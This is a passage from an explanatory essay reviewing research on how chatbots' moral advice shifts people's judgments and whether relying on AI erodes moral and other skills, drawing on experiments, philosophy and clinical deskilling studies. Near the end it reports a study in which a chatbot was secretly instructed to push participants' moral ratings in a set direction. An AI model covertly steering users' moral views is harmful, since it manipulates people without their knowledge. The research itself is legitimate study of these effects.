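The finding could be right and still be consistent with the others. A reasonable person might choose either laptop option, so a recommendation hardly needs defending. Venerina and colleagues chose answers that most people would reject, and when these came without reasons, several participants assumed that the AI had not had enough training. Reasons may matter little when a verdict already seems acceptable, and a great deal when it would otherwise look like a mistake. If so, reasons would make an AI's errors harder to notice. Ana might have wondered why the chatbot named her sister if it had given no explanation,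 but its tidy explanation kept her from wondering. No experiment has tested this idea directly.

A better test would use arguments that participants have not already thought of, ranging from strong to subtly flawed, and then give participants a new case where the same argument applies. People who were convinced by the argument should be better able to apply it to the new case than people who deferred, who have only the verdict on the old one. Without such a test, the evidence makes it likely that people often defer when the advice sounds acceptable, but it doesn't show how often.

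### How far does the advice move people?

The size of the effect varies widely. On the bridge dilemma, reversing ChatGPT's advice changed the share of people who approved of pushing by 43 to 54 percentage points. The researchers chose that dilemma because earlier work had found that advice had an unusually strong influence on it, so the result is a poor guide to the effect of moral advice in general.

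In Wolff's first study, people's choices matched the AI's advice 55 per cent of the time and human advice 54 per cent of the time. The direction of the advice was random, so about half of the choices would have matched even if everyone had ignored it. At a 55 per cent match rate, reversing the advice would have changed about one answer in ten.

Nearly all of that influence came from advice to respect a moral rule even at some cost, which raised the odds that people did so by 75 per cent when it came from an AI and 78 per cent when it came from a human expert. Utilitarian advice, which recommends whatever produces the best overall result, had no detectable effect from either source. Wolff suggests that an argument for harming someone draws attention to the harm and so puts people off. That explanation fits badly with responses to the bridge dilemma, where at least 70 per cent approved of pushing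 a man to his death after reading an argument for it.

The results were more even for everyday dilemmas. Wolff's second study had 754 participants and 20 dilemmas about helping others at some cost to oneself. For a typical person and dilemma, the published figures imply a 37 per cent chance of a selfish choice without advice. Selfish advice from an AI raised this to about 49 per cent, and generous advice lowered it to about 31 per cent. With human advice, the figures were 46 and 26 per cent. In the fourth study, people decided before they saw any advice, and many still changed their minds when the advice opposed their choice, so forming a view first gives only limited protection.

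All of these participants met their adviser minutes before following it. Working with an adviser for longer might make people more trusting, or it might teach them when to be sceptical. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months during a course, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with 4 million deaths.

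After the cadets had answered, the assistant advised them in writing to keep total deaths as low as possible, and 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The proportion was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot (49 per cent) or a human (48 per cent), though with groups this small the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The same assistant then advised the opposite, to protect civilians even if more people died overall. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to exactly their original answer.

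Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after a temporary influence. That can't be the whole explanation, because 19 cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at the start, and only one ended up less so. Some cadets may have followed whatever advice came last. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because the advice to protect civilians always came second and no group answered three times without advice.

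The cadets' own explanations don't settle the question either. Very few wrote that they were just doing what the assistant said, and many pointed out that their new choice led to the fewest deaths. But a person who defers and then looks for a justification would write the same thing. The study does show that the first shift was fragile, since one opposing recommendation undid most of it.

### Does distrust protect people?

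People say they don't want moral advice from machines. In four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants, people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones (Myers and Everett, 2025, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*). They were especially wary of advisers, human or AI, who gave utilitarian advice, and they expected AI to give it. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with the AI more often in future than they would with a human.

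People did not seem to act on this distrust in the experiments on everyday dilemmas, where AI advice did not have much less influence than human advice. Landes and colleagues cite cross-cultural research by Scott Claessens and others as further evidence that what people say about AI advisers differs from how they respond to them. In Landes and colleagues' third experiment, most participants said that the AI had not affected their answer and rejected the idea that its recommendation was itself a reason to change. Their average answers still moved, which suggests that distrust does little to limit the influence of advice on people who are already reading it.

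Distrust of chatbots may have more effect earlier, by keeping people from asking them for advice. The experiments can't measure this, because the researchers gave advice to people who hadn't requested it. People who choose to ask presumably distrust chatbots less, which could make them more receptive. But those who only want agreement might dismiss an answer that disagrees with them.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied which AI adviser people would choose to ask. The 121 participants filled in a values questionnaire, then read replies from three chatbots to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who puts family first, one chatbot recommended keeping the time because children need a parent who is present. Another gave the same advice, but because refusing now would leave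 the person free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the extra money would help care for the children.

Participants most often wanted to ask the chatbot that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite of the decision their values favoured. They chose it 40 per cent of the time, about 8 percentage points more than the chatbot that matched both their reasons and that decision, and 10 points more than the one that matched only the decision. This preference weakened when they considered the chatbots for new tasks. They also chose no chatbot more often as its role grew, from 12 per cent of choices when the task was to consult one to 38 per cent when it would act on the person's behalf.

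So people care about reasons when they choose an adviser, and many are willing to hear a conclusion that their own values would not suggest, which is healthier than wanting only agreement. But the study did not measure whether anyone changed their verdict, and people who prefer advisers with good reasons can still follow advice that has none. Errors could also be hardest to notice when a chatbot argues from a person's own values, because its arguments would sound like the person's own.

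### What is different about advice from AI?

In most of these comparisons, human advice influenced people about as much as AI advice did. This is a fair objection to treating the results as a problem with AI, since people took one another's moral advice, often uncritically, long before chatbots. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* accepts this objection and argues that the danger is how easy chatbots make it to get advice. A chatbot will answer at any hour, while a friend may be busy, ask awkward questions in return, or get tired of the subject.

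The other difference is that a single system can advise millions of people. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a moral question, and advice has the effect seen in Wolff's first study, so that 55 per cent of people choose an option after advice for it and 45 per cent after advice against it. If 1,000 people each ask a different friend, and the friends are also evenly divided, the effects cancel and 500 people choose each option. If all 1,000 ask a chatbot that always favours the same option, 550 choose it, which creates a majority. Hardly anyone would notice the chatbot's influence on their own decision because it is so small.

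A chatbot pushes everyone's moral judgments in the same direction only if it gives everyone the same answer. In December 2022, ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one person to save five, depending on how the user worded the question. The influence of such a chatbot partly cancels out, much as the influence of different friends does. A more consistent chatbot would usually be a better adviser, but it would also push more people in the same direction.

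AI advice may also affect people more privately than a group does. Venerina and colleagues had participants answer both aloud and in writing. Among those who had listened to the six actors, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many people went along with the group in public but kept their own opinion. With the AI that gave reasons, fewer than 3 per cent differed. This comparison doesn't depend on the paper's unclear measure of conformity, though the gap would also be small if the AI had changed nothing. People have little reason to pretend to agree with a machine, so when it does influence them, it probably changes what they actually think, at least for the moment.

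Whether such influence matters in practice depends a good deal on who else people listen to. When Wolff gave participants conflicting advice from an AI and a human, they did not generally prefer either source and judged the advice by its content and how helpful they found it. The cadets also abandoned the first recommendation once they heard the case against it. Ana's family could have made the case against the AI's answer, but she asks late in the evening, gets a clear answer within seconds, and sees no need to call her sister or anyone else.

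## Is moral judgment a skill that fades without practice?

If Ana could have judged her aunt's case well herself, she lost no ability by following the chatbot's advice. The experiments on moral advice measured people's verdicts immediately afterwards, or two weeks later at most, so they can't show whether taking advice for years would weaken the ability. The argument that it would comes mainly from philosophy, particularly Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015).

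"Deskilling" is a term from the sociology of work. In 1974 Harry Braverman described how factories moved the knowledge of skilled craftsmen into machines and management routines, which left workers with simpler jobs and less control. Vallor thinks technology could erode moral skill in a similar way. Her argument has four steps.

1. Practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act accordingly, depends on moral skills.
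2. People acquire these skills through repeated practice in suitable conditions.
3. Technology can take over or change the activities that give people this practice.
4. Where that happens, moral skills may fade or may never form.

The first step comes from Aristotle. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, illustrates it with honesty. Someone who wants to be honest still has to learn whom to tell the truth, when, how, and how much of it. To be virtuous, a person must also use this skill reliably and for the right reasons. Correcting AI values requires less than virtue, since a paid rater who spots an unfair answer is useful to a developer even if the rater only cares about the money.

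Aristotle also supplied the second step, when he wrote that people become builders by building and become just by acting justly. In *Virtue as a Skill*, Stichter distinguishes three versions of this comparison between virtues and skills. In the weak version, virtues draw on skills. In the moderate version, which was Aristotle's, people acquire virtues in much the same way as skills. In the strong version, virtues are skills. Vallor's argument does not need the strong version, because it concerns the moral skills that underlie virtue and requires only that people learn those skills by practice.

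Besides repetition, learners need good examples to follow, some motivation, and feedback on their mistakes. Feedback on moral judgments is often poor, which weakens the argument. If Ana had worked out the care arrangement alone and overlooked her sister's consent, she might never have learned of the mistake. She loses little practice by handing a case to an AI if she would have learned nothing from it herself. She loses more if she would otherwise have proposed the plan at a family dinner, where her sister could object.

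Stichter cites research on ageing experts as evidence that skills fade. It found that keeping up expertise takes the same kind of deliberate effort as acquiring it. But those experts had put in about 10,000 hours of focused practice, and few people have done anything comparable in ethics. Stichter compares ordinary morality to driving, where most people become competent and very few become experts. A commuter can probably still drive to work after a year without driving, even though a racing driver who stops training soon loses races. If most people's moral judgment is like the commuter's driving, it may fade slowly.

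Vallor's third step is easiest to see with robots that look after the sick, one of her own examples. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) explains that a nurse has to know what a patient needs and how to provide it in a way that comforts the patient, which takes experience with patients. The nurse loses that experience if a robot takes over all the care, but may gain more of it if the robot does only the exhausting work, such as lifting, and leaves the nurse more time to talk to patients.

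Vallor thinks technology can also build moral skill, which she calls moral upskilling. A military system could point out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or give them feedback on whether their habits fit professional standards, while leaving the decisions to them. She doubts that this will happen unaided, since market and cultural forces don't currently favour it. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she goes further and calls support for human moral and intellectual growth the only acceptable use of AI. One can accept the argument about deskilling without accepting this much stronger claim.

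### Which parts could fade?

Moral judgment involves several abilities, which don't necessarily decline together. A person has to notice that a case raises a moral question, identify which features matter, weigh them against each other, explain the conclusion, and hold to it under pressure.

Catching an error in an AI's answer depends most on noticing what it leaves out. The chatbot's plan for the aunt mentioned the sister's income and how near she lived. A reader who checked only those points would have found nothing wrong. Weighing matters more when the answer mentions everything relevant but gives some of it the wrong weight, as the chatbot arguably did by counting the brother's four years of nursing for so little.

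People can notice a problem without being able to explain it. Stichter describes Patricia Benner's study of nurses who had a record of making life-saving decisions in emergencies. Many could not fully explain how they had known what to do, and their colleagues took them less seriously as a result. A user with the same difficulty could still click thumbs-down, but could not tell a developer which rule to change. A user who notices an error but drops the objection when the chatbot fluently defends its answer has not corrected anything. Standing by a judgment is therefore also part of correction, though it probably depends as much on character as on skill.

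How fast each part would fade is a guess, because hardly anyone has measured moral deskilling. Explaining seems most at risk, because a chatbot writes out reasons on request and people seldom have to give their own in daily life. Weighing is also at risk, because people practice it mostly on difficult cases, which are the ones they are most likely to take to a chatbot. Noticing should last longer among people who spend their days with others, because a colleague's expression or a child's complaint keeps prompting it.

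Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, are less optimistic about noticing. They treat paying attention well as a moral skill in its own right and judge it by what people attend to, how much, in what way and for what reasons. A swimmer who watches a child struggling in shallow water while also tracking his lap time is attending to the right thing, but not closely enough. A babysitter who watches the child only because she fears a lawsuit is attending for a poor reason.

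People learn this skill from how others react. A small child may stare at someone in a wheelchair. Adults have usually learned, from being told off and from seeing people's irritation or gratitude, to consider the person's needs without seeing only the wheelchair. Tools also shape the skill. Friends who keep in touch by text become good at reading moods from messages and have less use for subtle physical cues.

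Schuster and Lazar worry about recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and videos a person sees. If an algorithm always decides what deserves attention, people get less practice at deciding for themselves, much as drivers of automatic cars become bad at changing gear. This could happen even if the algorithm chose well. Suppose Ana's social media feed always showed her a depressed friend's posts. She would respond each time, and might forget the friend once the posts stopped appearing.

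It is reasonable to extend the argument to chatbots, because a chatbot's answer also directs attention by presenting some features of a case and leaving out others. But Ana has to describe her aunt's situation before she gets an answer, so she has to decide what is worth mentioning. That gives her some practice at noticing, which scrolling through a feed does not require.

Schuster and Lazar acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and correlational. One study they cite found that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted, but easily distracted people may be drawn to using media that way. They also find it "hard to imagine" that so much time on social media has no effect elsewhere. This fits poorly with their view that the skill may be tied to particular settings. If, as they allow, learning to attend to one's own children does little to help one attend to strangers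 at a foreign railway station, a bad habit picked up on social media might not spread far either.

### Two routes to deskilling

*Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, an Australian National University project description by a team that Lazar directs, separates the philosophical case for moral deskilling from the empirical one. The first of its two philosophical arguments, which is close to Vallor's, is that moral judgment is practical wisdom, which requires experience, and that automation removes this experience.

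The project team calls this controversial because people might learn moral judgment purely intellectually, as they learn geometry. Ana could then become a better judge by reading the chatbot's reasons. The team expects to reply that judging well takes sensitivity to morally relevant features, which people are unlikely to have without much experience of them. This reply is plausible for noticing those features, since Ana won't learn from a list of principles that her sister's silence at dinner means something. It is weaker for weighing and explaining them, which people seem to learn partly from books and arguments.

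The second argument starts from the premise that people tend to defer to automated systems, many of which cannot show how they reached a result. The team imagines a high court replaced by an AI that announces verdicts without reasons. Lawyers would learn to predict the rulings and stop thinking about what justifies them. The argument applies less well to chatbots, which readily give reasons, than to the unexplained systems the team had in mind. Its conclusion could still hold for users who skip the reasons. The experiments on advice found that a recommendation without arguments often influences people about as much as one with them.

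The team considered AI too new for a study that follows people over years, so it proposed to draw on deskilling in other fields and to run experiments. In one, participants would do a task in which a machine made none, some or all of the moral decisions, and would then get a chance to cheat. A difference in cheating would be interesting, but it would not establish deskilling, because somebody who cheats after an hour of automated decisions may still know that cheating is wrong and temporarily feel less responsible.

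According to the project description, deskilling would matter even if AI systems currently gave excellent advice, because they learn from past data and so tend to reproduce past values, while moral standards change. People therefore need enough skill to carry out what the team calls "moral upgrades". For example, a chatbot trained only on text from 1950 would presumably have treated it as normal to assign an aunt's care to the nearest niece, and correcting it would have taken people whose moral judgment went beyond the values in that text.

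Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues make a similar argument about managers in a paper in the *Academy of Management Review*, described in the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026). In their view, managers develop practical wisdom through first-hand experience, reflection and dealing with people, and gradually lose it if they outsource too much of their thinking to generative AI. They expect this loss mainly under intense time pressure, when a manager uses AI as a shortcut and stops asking questions or seeking other views. They expect managers who know they will have to justify their decisions to fare better, because AI often explains its answers badly and these managers have to fill the gaps themselves, which exercises their judgment.

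The paper predicts these effects from a theoretical model and does not measure them. Still, its condition about accountability suggests who is most at risk. A manager who dismisses someone on a chatbot's advice may have to defend the decision to a tribunal, but Ana doesn't have to justify her decision to anyone unless her sister asks. Most private moral questions involve similarly little accountability.

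### Does the loss happen in people or in institutions?

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, accepts that moral deskilling is a danger but disagrees with Vallor about where it lies. Vallor had argued that soldiers learn military virtues only by practising them in war, so people who merely supervise autonomous weapons would lack the wisdom to overrule them. Hovd replies that military courage is a kind of courage, and that even a moderately virtuous person can apply much of that virtue in a new situation. If only combat could teach people to judge combat, most modern soldiers would have seen too little of it to learn, and elected politicians would have no standing to oversee an army.

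Hovd's example is Hugh Thompson, a US helicopter pilot who came upon American soldiers massacring unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968 and landed his aircraft between the troops and the fleeing civilians. Vallor cites Thompson as a model of military virtue. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a Georgia family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and to his years in the scouts and the Episcopal church. The example shows that moral skill from ordinary life can carry over to war, but many of the soldiers who did the killing presumably grew up with families and churches too, so it doesn't show that ordinary life reliably supplies enough of that skill.

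Vallor demands less of supervisors in her 2013 paper, which says they must have practised decisions "of the very same or a similar kind". Applied to chatbots, this is a sensible middle position. Someone who has never cared for an elderly relative can still see that the sister deserved a say, because they have learned from other situations that people resent it when others make plans for them. Rebera and Wood (2025) argue that drone pilots in Ukraine have clearly shown that martial virtues still matter, so distance from the battlefield has evidently not made moral skill obsolete. But those pilots still make decisions, and Vallor worries most about people who no longer do.

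Hovd's argument is less reassuring about chatbots than about weapons. He argues that soldiers can do without battlefield practice because their families, friends and communities have already taught them moral judgment. Chatbots give advice on family quarrels and friendships, so they could reduce practice in the same relationships where he says people learn to judge.

Hovd thinks the loss is more likely to occur in institutions. A skill depends partly on its surroundings, so a person can lose it without changing. He compares this to basketball, where leagues have changed the rules to curb dominant players, whose strengths then counted for less. Similarly, drones made air strikes cheaper and less risky for the side using them, so governments could carry out many more. Each strike might look much like older ones, but the whole campaign left civilians under constant threat. An operator trained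 to judge single strikes might miss this effect, and so might the officials responsible for oversight.

A similar problem can arise when people rate AI answers. A rater may reasonably accept one answer that assigns an aunt's care to the relative who lives nearest and earns the least. If a chatbot gives that answer to a million families, the pattern is troubling, but nobody who rates answers one at a time will see it. This can happen even when raters' moral judgment has not faded, and moral training would not fix it, because someone has to look at the answers together to see the pattern.

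Hovd sees little problem with ethical knowledge moving from people's heads into technology and institutional rules, provided the institution as a whole retains it. On this view, a developer with good written rules and auditors could keep correcting its models while the public got worse at moral judgment. But the institution would still need some people who regularly exercise moral judgment, because somebody has to notice when the rules themselves are wrong. *Rituals and Machines* also warns against treating deskilling as a matter of individual choice, since people learn moral conduct from shared customs. If Ana's whole family consulted chatbots before every difficult conversation, she could not easily stay in practice by being the only one who didn't.

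### Intuition and everyday practice

Many psychologists think that people reach most moral verdicts by quick intuition and find the reasons afterwards. If these intuitions come from temperament and early upbringing, they may not need practice, and adults who ask chatbots for moral advice should lose little of their own judgment.

Stichter's account of expertise offers a reply to this objection. A chess master also sees the right move at once and often can't explain it, but only because of years of practice. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman traces intuitive judgments to either prolonged practice or mental shortcuts, and we can't tell which produced a judgment from its speed. The quick sense that a plan leaves somebody out seems to come from practice, so the objection is reassuring mainly about gross errors, such as advice to steal the aunt's savings.

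The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought it absurd to say that someone has forgotten the difference between right and wrong, because learning the difference means coming to care about it, and people don't forget to care in the way they forget a date. McGrath (2019), in *Moral Knowledge*, disagrees, arguing that people can lose moral knowledge in the same ways as other knowledge, including by forgetting it. The atrophy argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns the ability to notice moral problems. Ana still cares about consent and would say so if asked, but she has stopped noticing when it is missing.

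A more serious objection is that people still practice moral judgment in daily life. Suppose Ana makes 20 small moral decisions a day, such as whether to interrupt a colleague or whose turn it is to cook, and faces one difficult question a month. If she takes every difficult question to a chatbot, she still makes about 600 decisions a month on her own, so measured by the number of decisions, she has lost almost no practice.

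Whether that settles the matter depends on which decisions maintain the skill. According to the research on expertise that Stichter describes, people improve by attempting things they can't yet do, and routine experience adds little after a certain point. By that standard, Ana has given up the only decisions hard enough to improve her judgment. The Australian National University team, however, argues that people learn to handle unusual cases by dealing with simple ones. The team fears automation that takes over the simple cases and leaves people the hard ones. Chatbots that give moral advice mostly take over the hard cases instead, so on this view Ana's 600 decisions should maintain her judgment reasonably well.

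The two views may apply to different abilities. Small decisions plausibly maintain the ability to notice moral problems, and difficult ones plausibly maintain the ability to weigh competing considerations. If so, ordinary life protects noticing, which is the ability people most need for detecting errors. Everyday roles also help. *Rituals and Machines* describes a "folk" account in which people acquire virtues as a by-product of trying to be, say, a good teacher, which takes fairness in grading and care for students. A chatbot that only gives advice leaves people in these roles, whereas a care robot may remove the role. A large loss of skill therefore looks unlikely for most adults, who use AI for moral questions only occasionally. It is more plausible for the small group who leave most of their moral questions to a chatbot and have few people around them to disagree with.

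### Losing the skill and never forming it

Hovd distinguishes a trumpeter who lets a skill lapse from a person who never practised enough to become good. The philosopher Charles Ess similarly writes of people who have forgotten what pursuing autonomy was about, or never learned it. Strictly, "atrophy" describes only people who once had the skill, but Vallor's argument covers both groups and is probably stronger for the young.

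One reason is that the argument needs fewer assumptions when it is about children. To conclude that Ana will lose her judgment, one has to show that a skill she has used for decades fades when she uses it less. For her thirteen-year-old daughter, it is enough that people need practice to acquire the skill, which is far less controversial. *Learning to be Moral* argues that moral competence comes from growing up in surroundings that develop a person's rational and emotional capacities, not from being taught moral principles. If so, a child could learn every principle a chatbot recites and still judge badly.

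Adults also have earlier experience to draw on. Ana remembers puzzling over such questions, so she may realise that she is out of practice, and she could probably recover the skill faster than a beginner could learn it. Her daughter has no such experience to compare with. If she has always asked a chatbot whether to pass on a friend's secret, its way of looking at the question may be the only one she knows, in which case she would struggle to see what it leaves out.

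Young people also learn a lot from their mistakes. A girl who repeats the secret sees how hurt her friend is the next morning, and remembers it. If a chatbot talks her out of repeating it, she misses that lesson, but her friend keeps her privacy. Young people's moral mistakes often hurt others, so less practice has benefits as well as drawbacks.

The claim about the young also calls for caution. Nearly all the young people in Gallup's survey had a close friendship, and parents and teachers correct children far more often than anyone corrects adults. Vallor herself recalls that people in the 1920s feared the telephone would ruin the capacity for moral interaction. The claim is also harder to test than the one about adults. Researchers can measure an adult's judgment before and after a period of heavy AI use, but someone who never formed the skill has no earlier level to compare against. Researchers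 would have to compare young people who use chatbots heavily with peers who don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways, such as loneliness and schooling.

Any effect on the correction of AI would also be delayed, because the adults who rate AI answers today mostly learned to make moral judgments before they could ask a chatbot. A child who was ten when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 will turn eighteen around 2030.

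## Has AI help been shown to leave people less able to judge alone?

A claim that AI help weakens a skill should pass a withdrawal test. In this test, researchers measure how well people perform alone, give a randomly chosen half of them AI help for a while, take it away, and compare the two halves on new cases. Experiments on mathematics and programming have come close to this design, and studies of doctors have included parts of it. Nobody appears to have run such a test on moral judgment, so the case for moral deskilling depends on how well the results for other skills apply to it.

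Researchers have to remove the AI before the final measurement because otherwise it does part of the work. They have to use new cases because people can remember an old answer without being able to produce another like it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, adds that researchers should test people after a delay, since good performance during practice often doesn't last.

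Random assignment matters because people who choose AI help may differ from people who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help if they wanted it, then alone again. In the last round, those who had asked for help gave 3.42 correct answers a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The AI may have made them slower, but slower solvers may also have been more likely to ask for help. The researchers used a statistical model to separate these two explanations, which is less convincing than randomly assigning who gets the AI.

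Learning less with AI is different from losing a skill. Suppose, with invented scores, that everyone starts at 50 out of 100, and that people who practise alone reach 70 while people who practise with AI reach 60. The AI users gained 10 points less, but they still improved. Atrophy would mean falling below 50. Most of the experiments involve people learning something new, so they provide evidence on whether AI slows learning, but only indirect evidence on whether it weakens a skill people already have.

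### Learning something new with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which involved nearly a thousand high-school students. They practised mathematics in about fifty classrooms in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students used a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, some used a version designed to protect learning, and some worked without AI.

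Practice grades were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the guided version, which gave hints instead of solutions. When the students then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17 per cent lower than those who had never had a chatbot. The guided version largely removed this harm. Fan notes that its users had no statistically detectable deficit, which does not show that they had none.

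Adults can do worse on their own after a few minutes of AI help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, all participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had help from a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for the others.

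That gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying from the chatbot. The second experiment used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap was smaller, at 71 against 77 per cent among 585 people.

Most of the AI users in the second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent in the group without AI. People chose how to use the chatbot, so this difference doesn't show that asking for answers lowered their scores. Participants who had a chatbot but said they never used it solved 89 per cent, well above the group without one. Having a chatbot they didn't use can't have taught them anything,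 so they were probably better at fractions to begin with. The early test had only three simple problems and could easily have missed this.

Some of the drop came from people trying less hard. In the first experiment, people who had just lost access to the chatbot skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, compared with 11 per cent in the other group. The difference in the second experiment was smaller and not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI gets people used to immediate answers, so working something out feels like more trouble than before. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot presumably doesn't make people unable to subtract fractions, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted until the next day.

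Programmers had a similar problem in an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026. They worked with an unfamiliar software library, either with an AI assistant or by hand. Those who used AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, and they hadn't finished significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work.

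Most evidence over longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It checked their practice records for signs that AI was doing work they would once have done themselves. Among most users, stronger signs were associated with slower improvement in skill, but this was not the case among those linked to the teams for two elite competitions. The strongest programmers may use AI to supplement their practice, though they may also differ from other users in ways unrelated to AI.

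Fan describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT became available, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores then fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. A school that saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that its students were improving.

Other novices learned more with AI and kept most of what they had learned. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly assigned some students access to AI, then tested everyone without it. Students who had no access averaged 56.3 per cent, and those who had access averaged 6.7 percentage points more. A week later the gap was still 5.1 points, and the AI group wrote somewhat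 better essays unaided.

Perhaps these results differ from the Turkish ones because the AI took over a different part of the work. In the mathematics sessions, it could solve problems for the students, who later had to solve problems alone. The undergraduates used it most often to explain concepts. They spent 12 per cent less time writing and 10 per cent more time reading and searching, and the test covered what they had read. Students who had AI write for them produced better essays at first, but lost this advantage when they had to write alone.

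Cruces, Fernandez Meijide and colleagues (2026) similarly found, in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, that people who used AI intensively did substantially better on a later task only if they had also put sustained effort into the first one. So people probably learn from the thinking they do themselves, whether or not an AI helps with the rest. But Fan points out that no experiment has directly randomised how much of the thinking people do. Researchers have randomised the type of AI or access to it, and then observed how people used it.

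### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best evidence about established skills comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 of them at four Polish centres. They had practised for 27.6 years on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They then did some colonoscopies with it and others without it, depending on the date.

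The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This is closer to atrophy than anything in the student experiments, because the doctors did worse than they had before. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. The doctors may have done worse because they were more rushed. The study counted 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. The number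 of advanced adenomas found per examination also hardly changed, though these were too rare for this to be strong evidence.

A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. Six of the doctors had already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. The 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before AI and in 27.2 per cent after its removal.

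A fall as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely among the experienced Norwegian doctors, but a smaller one remains plausible. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after AI than before, and the data are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent, with a plausible range of 11 to 47 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

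The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid little attention to it, and if so, they had not come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI. After the AI was removed, the rate returned to about its old level, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. But an average of about 17 months passed between these doctors' first and last phases, and the experience they gained in that time could have hidden a small loss of skill.

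A longer Japanese study is also fairly reassuring. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it covered 53 endoscopists over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in examinations they did without AI, and the others showed no significant change. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had trained with AI did better in later independent work, although it studied only six doctors.

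*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skills, and treated it as an early signal. It left out the Norwegian and Japanese studies, which weaken that signal. Experts may lose some skill when they work with AI, but the evidence doesn't establish this.

### What the moral experiments measured

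Experiments on moral advice usually don't test people after the AI is taken away. Venerina and colleagues, for instance, recorded people's answers while the supposed AI was still taking part. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30 per cent of participants completely reversed a moral judgment after a chatbot argued against it. This result doesn't show that they became less able to judge alone, and some of them may have been right to change their minds.

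Two studies did test people again after their chatbot conversations had ended. In one of them, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and four co-authors asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scenario, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot had secret instructions to try to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below it. For the other four, it made small talk about topics like cats and dogs.

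| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
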